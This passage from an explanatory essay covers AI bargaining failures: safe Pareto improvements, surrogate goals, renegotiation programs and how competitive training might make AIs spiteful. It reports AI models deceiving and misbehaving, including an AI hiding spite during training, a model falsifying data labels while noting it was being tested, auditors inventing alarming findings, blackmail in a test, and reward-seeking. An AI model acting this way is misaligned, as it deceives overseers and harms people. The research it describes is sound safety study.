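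The same exception could spoil a negotiation. Suppose two companies start with identical copies of a CDT agent in January, and each copy rewrites itself in March. In June they meet in the one-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and neither can read the other's code. They will probably choose alike, but only because they were already alike before March. Each therefore treats the other's choice as independent of its own, so both defect and get 1. This could happen even if they became far more intelligent between March and June. Two copies of an EDT agent could get 3 each, because each would see its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate.

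People who work on decision theory disagree about how far this generalises. Some think decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, and that intelligent agents have no reason to end up with the same one. Others point out that decision theories converge a lot, since even a CDT agent will arrange to cooperate with copies whose behaviour its commitment can influence. On this view, decision theories resemble starting beliefs about the world, which usually converge as evidence accumulates unless someone has ruled out a possibility completely.

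How much an AI's inherited attitude matters also depends on what the AIs can show each other. If two CDT agents can inspect each other's code and make conditional commitments, each has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, because its commitment causes the other to cooperate. The inherited attitude matters more when they can't inspect each other, or when they made their decisive choices before they could. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, reportedly thought they had to solve decision theory before anyone built a superintelligence, because they feared failures like these. That requirement seems too demanding, but a developer who rewards one answer to Newcomb's problem because it sounds sensible may be making a longer-lasting choice than they realise.

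### Improving the feedback

The most direct remedy is better feedback on conflicts. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni recommend studying what feedback people give AIs in conflict situations and how to improve it. Developers could, for instance, ask experienced negotiators to rate difficult cases, and to judge how the AI reached a decision separately from the decision itself. That would give an AI clearer information about meta-preferences. The three also suggest a manual to help overseers train their AIs to avoid failures of cooperation. One instruction might be to keep AIs from reasoning about some topics, such as distant superintelligences.

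Experts would still disagree about hard cases, and human diplomacy may be a poor guide to bargaining between programs that can read each other's code. Expert feedback might mostly replace non-experts' mistakes with experts' mistakes. But experts' mistakes would probably be less crude, and experts who disagree openly might at least teach an AI that the question is unsettled.

It also matters whether the AI learns about the person before advising them. In the drift model, if the AI spends five rounds learning first, its estimate falls from 0.6 to about 0.27. Once it starts advising, its estimate and the person's view converge at about 0.22 instead of 0.30. An overseer could get much of this benefit by writing down their views on war and compromise before the first briefing, and by asking some colleagues to work without the AI for comparison. Competition makes waiting difficult, because a government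 that waits for its AI to learn goes without AI advice while its rival gets it.

Developers could also look for hidden bias the way Betley and colleagues did, by changing one detail that shouldn't matter. They might describe the same naval incident twice with the countries' names swapped, and compare the two estimates of whether the attack was deliberate. This would reveal a bias towards one country, but not a bias towards firmness that was equally strong in every case. Training the bias away may be harder than finding it, because a single answer can look reasonable and the bias shows only in the comparison. In the grading experiment, an instruction to be fair removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

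DiGiovanni plans evaluations of how models reason about bargaining, including whether they are overconfident on questions that experts still dispute and whether they fail to look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. One simple remedy would be to add good material on the subject to training data. DiGiovanni focuses on narrow and unambiguous errors because broader attempts to change how AIs bargain could have large harmful side effects. The work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported initial evaluations of whether models make commitments that unwisely close off later options in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), and said that very limited capacity was holding back progress.

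In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano makes the more ambitious proposal to separate people's thinking from competition altogether. AIs would handle the competition while the people they serve have the time and safety to work out what they want. If this worked, people could think slowly or change their minds without losing power for it, and pressure from rivals wouldn't decide which values survive.

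This would be hard to do for bargaining. An AI negotiating today can't wait for years of undisturbed thought to tell it what its overseer would give up. It could keep its commitments short and reversible, but a rival may refuse such terms. The overseer's AI would also have to block manipulation by other people's AIs, which would require distinguishing manipulation from good but unwelcome arguments.

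Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, worries that even a well-meaning AI could corrupt its overseer's judgement. People formed their moral intuitions in familiar conditions, and those intuitions may fail in unfamiliar ones, much as an image classifier fails on pictures unlike its training data. An AI searching for arguments that will convince its overseer could find one that is convincing but wrong. It's much easier to measure whether someone accepts an argument about values than whether the argument is right, so AIs may improve faster at persuading people than at helping them think.

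Shielding people from all such influence would preserve the naive views that DiGiovanni worries about. If the person had badly underestimated an aggressive rival, the move from 0.2 to 0.3 that the drift model treats as corruption could be learning. Overseers could more easily tell learning from corruption if they wrote down in advance what evidence would change their minds. A president who became more hawkish could then check whether the change came from evidence on the list, such as an invasion plan found by spies, or merely from reading a hundred resentful briefings. However, the list wouldn't cover arguments that nobody had thought of yet, and people may need an AI's help most with those.

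## What could limit the damage of failed bargaining, and can that work be left to aligned AIs?

Better feedback may teach AIs to bargain more carefully, but two careful AIs can still make incompatible demands. The harm then depends on what they do next, and they may be able to greatly reduce it without first agreeing on who should get what.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts. If only one representative demands the desert, that country gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, their armies fight and each country gets −3. The representatives could also leave their armies at home, but a rival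 with an army could then invade, so neither would normally consider it.

Now suppose both parliaments order their representatives to leave the armies at home, but reward them as if conflicting demands were still worth −3. The representatives' rewards haven't changed, so they should demand the desert in exactly the same cases as before. But if both demand it, the armies don't fight, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All other results stay the same.

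This is a safe Pareto improvement, because neither country can end up worse off than it would have been, however the representatives bargain. The parliaments don't need to agree on a fair split, since a country that would have got the desert still gets it. They also don't need to predict the negotiation. In one equilibrium of the original game, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The arrangement works just as well if war would actually break out half the time. It can also work when both sides are overconfident. If Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia will give way, it will reject an equal split, but it loses nothing by accepting this arrangement.

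Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments also need conditional commitments, because if only one country left its army at home, it would risk being invaded.

### Surrogate goals

A similar substitution can make threats less harmful. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she would hate the sphere as much as she would hate dying. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he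 makes the sphere and she is still alive.

People can't easily change their values like this, but developers could give an AI such a goal. Suppose an AI gives in to nine threats in ten, and its rival carries out the tenth. If the AI's overseer loses 100 when that happens, the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 per threat. If the rival threatens the surrogate goal instead, and the overseer loses only 1 when a threat is carried out, the average loss falls to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The AI gives in just as often as before, so the rival has no reason to change its demands.

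The overseer still loses by giving in, though. If it loses 20 with each concession, that adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to its losses per threat, with or without the surrogate goal. A surrogate goal therefore reduces the destruction from extortion without making extortion less profitable.

The rival must also find the surrogate threat at least as attractive as the original one. The rival would go back to threatening people if the AI gave in to surrogate threats only half the time, but an AI that gave in more readily than before would attract more threats. Baumann therefore recommends a goal that leaves threats about as attractive as they were. DiGiovanni would give the rival a small advantage by having the AI treat a surrogate threat as seriously as an ordinary threat that takes slightly more resources to carry out. But the two sides may not know how the resources needed for each threat compare. In *Challenges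 to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann considers private information one of two key obstacles to the idea.

Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. If he suspects a trick, he will threaten her life as before. He might threaten her life and the sphere together to put more pressure on her. Once she cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide this, because she doesn't want anyone to threaten to make one. Announcing the change is therefore easier before she makes it. An AI could have the goal from the start, or let its rival study a copy, though the rival would then need to know that the copy is genuine.

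### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn that money instead. The method succeeds if the model gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it would have given in to the ordinary one.

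Training the model on examples or splitting the task into three separate prompts worked much better than simply explaining the goal to it. With separate prompts, the model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. Hiding the surrogate goals in the last step matters because a model may not give in if its prompt shows that nobody will suffer. That would violate Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that players treat games with the same structure the same way.

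The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. If the model finds no surrogate threat, it answers the original question as usual, so it shouldn't start opposing people who burn banknotes for reasons other than making a threat, such as art.

These results show that the behaviour is possible in short, artificial scenarios. The training used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models may do better. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to correct this before they could test anything. They also didn't test whether a rival would trust the AI's new goal enough to threaten it.

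### Simulated wars and renegotiation

AIs could also bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, where A had a 60% chance of winning, a real war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. A simulated war with the same odds would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because neither side would suffer losses from fighting. People have sometimes done something similar by having two champions fight in place of two armies.

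A renegotiation program applies this more generally. An agent using one keeps its original strategy if the other side isn't using one too. If both sides are, each makes the same demands as before, but if they would end up in conflict, each proposes a less harmful outcome. If their proposals match, they carry out that outcome instead.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A won't accept less than a 50% share for its values. B demands 80% for its own and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. A refuses, so B sets off the device. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. A takeover attempt would still be very bad, but better for both than the end of the world.

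### Why an AI might refuse

Even if a change would leave every agent better off than their original strategies would, accepting it might not be in each agent's interest. Agent A might worry that agent B will demand more once B knows A has a fallback. A can partly address this by offering the fallback only if B doesn't raise its demands. But B might refuse to take part at all, and bargain harder against any AI known to use fallbacks.

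The two sides may also prefer different improvements. A might insist on a lottery that it wins 60% of the time because that was its chance in a war, while B insists on an even chance. Neither side would do worse under either lottery than by fighting, but if neither gives way, they will fight anyway. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea, the two sides don't have to argue about the prize, but they may argue about the fallback instead.

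*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that agents can overcome these problems under certain conditions. In its example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing.

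Each assistant's program lists a set of results it would accept, rather than proposing one fallback. If the sets overlap, a rule picks one of the shared results. The first assistant can safely include the third slot, which gives the other employer 1. That employer would also get 1 by giving in completely, so the offer gives the second assistant no reason to hold out. The second assistant can include the third slot for the same reason, so both employers get at least 1.

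An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. More generally, the theorem guarantees each agent at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. This can be a poor deal, since the assistants' employers might get 1 each when the first two slots are worth 4 in total. But it would rule out the worst disasters. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that two powers would avoid annihilation if both would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated.

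The conditions are demanding, however. The agents must commit independently of each other, be able to read each other's programs, and know how much every agent values each outcome. They must also believe that nobody will punish them for offering the fallback, and choose the more accommodating program when they expect to do equally well with either. Independence is a strong assumption, because in a commitment race each agent tries to commit before the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need independence, but still wants to check this more precisely.

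### When conflict becomes cheap

Even if both sides accept a fallback, they may demand more because failure no longer hurts them much, just as people may drive less carefully when they have insurance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) offers a way to remove this incentive. In its example, melting ice has opened a sea route between two countries. Each country can announce a claim to the disputed part or send its navy. If both announce claims, they get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

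A country does better by sending its navy only if it thinks there is less than a 3/13 chance (about 23%) that the other will do the same. If the countries made war less destructive, so that each got −4 from a war, the limit would rise to 3/7 (about 43%), and both would have more reason to risk one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the countries play a "token game" first. Each country writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and both have already committed to what they will do for each combination. Each new payoff is the old one multiplied by 0.6, plus 2. If both write "announce", each gets 3.2. If only one writes "navy", it still gets 5, but the other now gets 2. If both write "navy", each gets −4. (The published table has −5.5, which doesn't match the formula.) Both countries do at least as well as before in every case. Because all the payoffs are rescaled in the same way, the limit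 is still 23%.

The extra value comes from options that the countries would normally ignore. One country can use the whole sea route more productively than two can share it. So when only one writes "navy", they draw lots for the whole route, and that country has a two-thirds chance of winning. But the token game can still lead to war. When both write "navy", they can get an average of −4 by tossing a coin between joint control and a real war. They can't make this result any less bad while preserving everyone's incentives, because the other results would then have to improve by more than the sea route's value allows.

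Token games also need less trust than surrogate goals. Neither side has to inspect the other's AI, because everyone can see afterwards whether both sides kept their promises. A court or the fear of a bad reputation can then enforce the agreement. But two governments close to war have no court to enforce it, and a country that loses the draw may decide that the sea route matters more than its reputation.

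*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers players who can also commit to destroying some of their own gains, paying each other, or selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. With outsiders involved, safe Pareto improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, these tools, especially payments between players, made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and larger. An outsider rich enough to insure two superpowers against war may be hard to find, so payments between the two sides seem more practical.

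### The same demands as without a fallback

For other kinds of fallback, the agents need some other assurance that nobody will raise their demands. One possible requirement is participation independence, which means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. DiGiovanni describes an AI that meets this requirement by demanding 60% in either case. But it may have chosen 60% because it expected its rival to join. If it had known that the rival wouldn't, it would have demanded only 50%.

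Suppose the rival stays out and demands 45%. A demand of 50% would have left room for a settlement, but 60% and 45% add up to 105%. Because there is no fallback, the mere prospect of a safe Pareto improvement has caused a real war.

A stricter requirement, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, would rule this out. The AI would have to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the rival wouldn't join, which in this case is 50%. Some researchers consider this requirement important, but it is less clear why a rival would insist on it, since participation independence already ensures that joining doesn't raise the demand the rival faces.

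It could also be very hard to satisfy. A government that expects to have surrogate goals in twenty years might take more risks in the meantime, and each decision could affect its later demands. One critic, discussing bandits who can make their threats unarmed, didn't see how anyone could commit to responding as they would have if that option had never existed. History might have gone so differently that the comparison makes little sense. An AI could perhaps record what it would demand before anyone tells it about fallbacks, but this would help only with disputes that somebody had foreseen.

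### The case for leaving it to aligned AIs

These problems are hard, which might be a good reason to let aligned AIs solve them. An aligned AI wants to spare its overseer needless losses. A safe Pareto improvement makes both sides better off, so neither AI needs to be generous to want one. By the time AIs can start a catastrophic war, they will probably understand game theory far better than the few people who study it now. They will also know things people today must guess, such as how well AIs can verify each other's commitments. People who try to shape the details in advance may only build their own mistakes into the AIs.

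AI's recent record strengthens this argument. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The theorems about safe Pareto improvements are much easier than those problems. DiGiovanni agrees that AIs will probably use such improvements by default.

The disagreement is over how much risk remains if aligned AIs would probably have a fallback ready. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a failed negotiation that would be catastrophic without a fallback, and a 90% chance that the AIs would have one. The remaining risk is 0.5%. If early work raised the 90% to 95%, the risk would fall to 0.25%. That reduction is small compared with the total risk from AI, but so much is at stake that it could still be worth a few people's careers.

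The best reason to doubt that the AIs can handle everything is that someone may rule out an option before they can use it. Brell's AI was banned from changing its goals without human approval, so it could no longer change them once its overseers were dead. DiGiovanni gives a similar example. If an AI in that position still cares about what its overseers valued, a rival can threaten those things. Even if the AI understands the problem perfectly and can prove that both sides would gain from a surrogate goal, it can't adopt one because the people who would have to approve it are dead.

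Commitments can have the same effect. An AI that has committed unconditionally to carrying out a particular threat can't later accept a simulated version instead. Adopting a surrogate goal too late may also undermine its benefits. An AI that sets its demands before adopting the goal knows that its rival's threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, so it has less reason to be careful about what it demands. If it adopts the goal first, it has to take those threats seriously when setting its demands.

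Aligned AIs may also have too little time, because a dispute could break out before anyone has set up a fallback. This concern is weaker if AI progress is gradual enough to give them even a few months on the problem, since they work quickly and an agreement not to use doomsday devices doesn't require a perfect theory.

Finally, a generally capable AI may not be good at bargaining. Macé and colleagues point out that an AI might gain power without being good at avoiding bargaining failures, and that even extremely capable agents could start from different beliefs and make incompatible demands. The second point seems sound, but it doesn't show that these agents would also fail to find a fallback, since fallbacks exist for agents that can't agree on anything else. Whether AIs will reason well about fallbacks is partly an empirical question, and there is very little evidence on it.

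### How well do present models reason about this?

In April 2026 DiGiovanni reported that models helped with some tasks but were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. This was an impression from using the models in research, not a measured result. Models have improved since, so it may already be out of date.

The formal tests are at an even earlier stage. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way to start testing models, next steps, and a rough idea of what should count as a clear failure. By the summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk had published only a brief report on its first tests and was still building a benchmark of how well models understand the subject.

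The planned tests cover misunderstandings as well as overconfidence and hasty commitments. A model might fail to recognise a safe Pareto improvement after reading the definition, or reject one because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much researchers can learn about future models from present ones.

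AI can settle famous conjectures and still be bad at reasoning about how agents ought to bargain. One explanation is that mathematicians can check a proof, often with a computer, so developers can reward a model for getting it right. There is no such test for arguments about bargaining. If people reward the arguments that persuade them, they may end up with models that argue persuasively for wrong conclusions.

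A computer could check that the conclusion of DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 theorem follows from its assumptions, but the theorem could still be a bad guide for a real AI if those assumptions don't hold. One of them is that agents don't expect others to respond to a fallback by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni now thinks the program in the paper needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. A rival that pushes for more still gets the fallback if it fails, so it has little to lose by trying.

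However, mathematical and conceptual work overlap. An AI could search for programs that exploit a proposed fallback, and people could verify any it found, as they would a counterexample in mathematics. AIs could also check whether a long body of arguments is consistent. DiGiovanni expects models to become able to help with more conceptual tasks, perhaps quite quickly. AIs will therefore probably soon do most of the formal work and find many of the mistakes in it, but it is much less certain that they will choose the right assumptions, or that their overseers will be able to tell when they have.

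### What has to happen early

Most of the theory can wait for better AIs. People don't need to decide now which lottery two rival powers should accept, or find the best rule for choosing between fallbacks. If they leave these questions open, aligned AIs can answer them later with more knowledge of the actual dispute.

Developers do need to avoid rules and commitments that would prevent AIs from using the answers. With fairly little effort, they could let an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it has no human left to ask, and require it to consider a fallback before it makes an irreversible demand.

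The question of which commitments AIs should make first is harder to postpone. If rivals will insist on foreknowledge independence, AIs may need surrogate goals before they make any other serious commitments. Researchers would then have to settle early at least whether this order matters, or developers would have to give AIs surrogate goals without knowing.

Baumann considers whether an AI could adopt a surrogate goal before working out the details, by caring about whichever goal it would choose if it had worked them out. But a rival can't threaten a goal that nobody has identified, so it might threaten people instead. To protect them, the AI would need to settle on a specific goal, and convince its rival that it cares about that goal, before the first threat.

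## Can the worst outcomes be made less likely if intent alignment fails?

Developers could avoid the danger by not building powerful AIs that act on their own. If they build such AIs and alignment fails, they may still have some influence over how bad the result is. But people can't rely on misaligned AIs to finish the work on fallbacks for people's benefit.

Two misaligned AIs could both end human control yet cause very different amounts of suffering. Suppose both have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The first kills everyone quickly because people are in the way. The second also has the goal of frustrating people's wishes, so it keeps them alive. Only the second has a reason to cause suffering for its own sake, though the first might still cause a lot as a by-product if its factories ran on software that can feel.

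In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Its targets might be everyone, a particular group, or only those who have wronged it. Spite also makes an AI more willing to fight, because it leaves fewer settlements that the AI prefers to war. This matters to people even if alignment fails for only some AIs, because an aligned AI that shared the world with a misaligned one could keep part of it for people, and a war between the two could destroy that part.

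### How competition could make an AI spiteful

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that developers who cannot choose an AI's goal might still be able to avoid training that rewards it for harming others. In their example, two imaginary AI-run vaults, called SmartVaults, guard diamonds, and developers reward each vault when its camera shows the diamond in place. A vault might learn the goal of keeping a diamond in the picture instead of protecting the real one, and a photograph taped over the lens would satisfy that goal equally well. Perhaps nobody knows how to prevent that.

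Let r1 be one vault's reward and r2 its rival's. If the developers keep whichever vault does better than the other, they favour a vault that tries to maximise

r1 − a × r2,

where a is the weight it puts on its rival's loss. A vault that cares only about r1 is already misaligned, but it has no objection to the other vault doing well. If a is above zero, it wants the other camera to show an empty shelf. The developers might be able to keep a at zero by changing how they pick the winner, even if they can't make either vault care about diamonds.

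Suppose a vault must choose between two actions. Action C gives 6 points to each vault, while action H gives 5 to the vault that chooses it and 1 to its rival. Selection by absolute score favours C, but selection by rank favours H, because H produces a win and C only a tie. A vault that subtracts a times its rival's score from its own values C at 6 − 6a and H at 5 − a, so it prefers H when a is above 0.2. If each vault makes this choice once, they end up with 12 points each if both choose C and 6 each if both choose H.

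Clifton compares this to the evolution of spite. Natural selection also depends on relative success, so a tendency to harm others can spread even if it also harms the animal that has it. The advantage of spite shrinks as the group grows. With n rivals, a vault that chooses H loses 1 point and lowers its rivals' average score by 5/n, so its standing against the average improves only if it has fewer than five rivals. In a group of 100, a vault that harms one rival mostly helps the other 98. Developers who need to compare agents could therefore reduce the pressure towards spite by comparing each with a large group. This might not work if they keep only the best agent, because an agent could still benefit from sabotaging its closest competitor.

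Spite can also benefit an agent indirectly, because opponents may back down from one known to be spiteful. Training that includes many games like Chicken could favour AIs that actually want to hurt opponents who won't give way. AIs that learn by imitating people might also copy the human habit of taking revenge even when it brings no benefit.

Macé and colleagues give another example in which training might never correct an excessive punishment. A group of agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Since nobody betrays anyone, no agent ever carries out the punishment, so training never penalises its harshness. The agents could then inflict a terrible punishment the first time a real opponent breaks a promise.

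The remedies for spite are fairly simple in principle. Developers could score agents by absolute performance, replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, remove examples of pointless retaliation from the training data, and look for situations that provoke spite and train against it. They could also reward agents for helping each other, although an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way poses its own dangers.

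Deciding which behaviour to remove may be harder, because an AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. A test could put an AI up against an opponent that has cheated it and that it will never meet again, with nobody else watching. Punishment would not deter anyone in that situation, so an AI that accepted a loss to punish the opponent would probably be vengeful.

Reducing spite could also backfire, because an aligned AI without a reputation for spite might get worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. Rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have fixed their demands before they could find out. And if the AI is misaligned, people lose little when it gets a bad deal.

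### Does present training reward harming others?

Developers often score a model's attempts at a task relative to each other, but usually one attempt cannot interfere with another. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, a model tries the same task several times, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. The attempts run separately, so the model cannot improve one attempt's rank by sabotaging the others.

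Relative scoring also has advantages that developers would want to keep. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations. With the best version of this method, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. A general rule against relative scoring would needlessly prevent such training. It would be enough to avoid relative scoring when agents can affect each other's results, as they can in negotiations and competitive games. Training in these settings may become more common as developers prepare agents to work in groups.

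Even when harming others does pay, training can strengthen the behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads under GRPO. The push it gets from each batch of attempts is proportional to π × Ā, where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage over the whole group. If these attempts score g standard deviations above the others, then Ā = (1 − π)g, so the push is proportional to

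π(1 − π)g.

For the same g, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts gets only about a twenty-fifth of the push of one that appears in half of them. So developers could slow the spread of spite either by making it rarer before reinforcement learning starts or by reducing the reward for it. Across 318 training runs, the Beam team found that both quantities together predicted the changes better than the starting frequency alone. The starting frequency was still informative, but some behaviours became much more or less common during reinforcement learning.

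Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, enough variety can always make reward-seeking dominate, but the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed.

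Training AIs in varied environments could discourage spite or encourage it. If harming others is rewarded in only a few environments, an AI that always wants to harm them will do worse than one that works out what each environment rewards. Varied training might then produce AIs that harm others only when they gain by it. Such AIs would be misaligned, but people could at least offer them something better than what they would gain by causing harm. If most of the environments are competitive, however, spite may be a strategy that works in almost all of them.

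Reward-seeking doesn't always increase during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce Højmark and colleagues' result with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such increase. OpenAI's o3 and Olmo 3 were trained differently, so both results could be right.

### Would the change last?

An AI could learn to be ruthless in games without becoming spiteful elsewhere, much as people play chess to win without wishing their opponents harm. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how agents from over 100 sequences of training tasks behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. In a competitive game, an agent may learn the goal of lowering the opponent's score if that score is more salient than its own. In a complicated environment,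 developers may find it hard to tell which score will be more salient to a large model.

The timing of developers' interventions may also matter. Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how a misaligned AI gets its goal, one of which assumes that training is strongly path-dependent. On this account, the AI starts with a mixture of crude motives, such as winning games or pleasing graders, and some of them later settle into a single goal. Once the AI understands its training, it behaves well to protect that goal. Developers would then need to act before the goal settles, and to predict which crude motives their training creates and which will survive.

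If training is not very path-dependent, an AI's early motives have little effect on its final goal, which depends mostly on what the scoring rule rewards and which goals neural networks learn most easily. A less competitive scoring rule would help if the AI ended up caring about something close to that rule. But it might do nothing if networks tend to learn an unrelated goal and pretend to care about the rule.

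Once an AI is pretending, training against spite may only teach it to hide its spite. It could choose C every time in training and H after deployment. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes a similar difficulty in testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being in a test in 41–51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A low rate of spite would be just as hard to interpret in a model that mentions being tested this often.

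Removing spiteful examples from the data might not work either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. They found that deleting examples of unwanted behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly. For instance, Gemini sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed this behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. If spite spreads in the same way, developers may need to take their examples from a model that isn't spiteful, rather than just delete the obviously spiteful ones.

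All these conditions reduce the expected benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of misaligned AIs would be spiteful, that developers have a 30% chance of preventing the early motive, and that preventing it has a 30% chance of changing the final goal. The expected share of spiteful AIs then falls from 10% to 9.1%. Macé and colleagues are not confident that the approach will work at all, but they think it's worth some effort because a few of the measures would take little work and be easy for developers to accept. For example, developers would lose little by not training an AI on a competitive game that teaches it nothing useful.

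### Malevolent personas

A model could also become malicious without any reward for harming others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* studies personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to appear together. Its examples include Microsoft's Bing Chat, which briefly threatened users and was jealous of a user's wife. Other models have turned malicious after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences or after learning to cheat for reward. In such cases, reinforcing one trait may have brought out the rest of the persona.

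If spite arises this way, removing competitive games won't be enough. But developers might deal with several dangerous traits at once by finding the persona that connects them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is particularly concerned with spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. By the summer of 2026 it had decided to focus its experiments on malevolent personas. *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing such personas would probably reduce the risk of human extinction as well as s-risks.

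Much of this work aims at selective generalisation, which means teaching a model a useful skill from some data without teaching it a harmful trait in the same data. One method is to ask for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and leave out the request afterwards. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, a model trains on answers that are all in Spanish and all in capitals. If the training prompts include the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed. This may be because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, so training changes its default language less.

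Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. They first train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on data that contains both the trait and the useful skill. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, training pushes the second less strongly to produce it.

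Developers could try to reduce spite by training one adapter to make a model spiteful, attaching it while a second adapter learns to negotiate against tough opponents, and then removing the first. If this worked, the model would keep the negotiating skill and lose most of the spite. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* reports that adapters suppress unwanted traits more strongly than prompting does, and that they also work for traits that are hard to produce with an instruction. Spite may be one of those traits, since a model that has learned to be polite may not become truly spiteful when prompted.

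Such results need careful interpretation, because a method can make a model less malicious just by making it learn less of everything. A critic of an earlier experiment asked the researchers to compare how much wanted and unwanted behaviour each method preserved. The abstract of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a better trade-off between the two than prompting and some other methods achieved.

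The model may also learn to show the trait only in conditions like those of its training. It would then pass an ordinary test but might become spiteful again in a negotiation that resembled the training data. Another 2026 paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, addresses this kind of problem.

It's also unclear how well personas describe an AI that is far more capable than today's models and trained with much more reinforcement learning. Such an AI might play a kind character very well while pursuing other goals. Personas seem most useful for preventing malice early, before an AI has a reason to pretend.

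### Making AIs averse to risk

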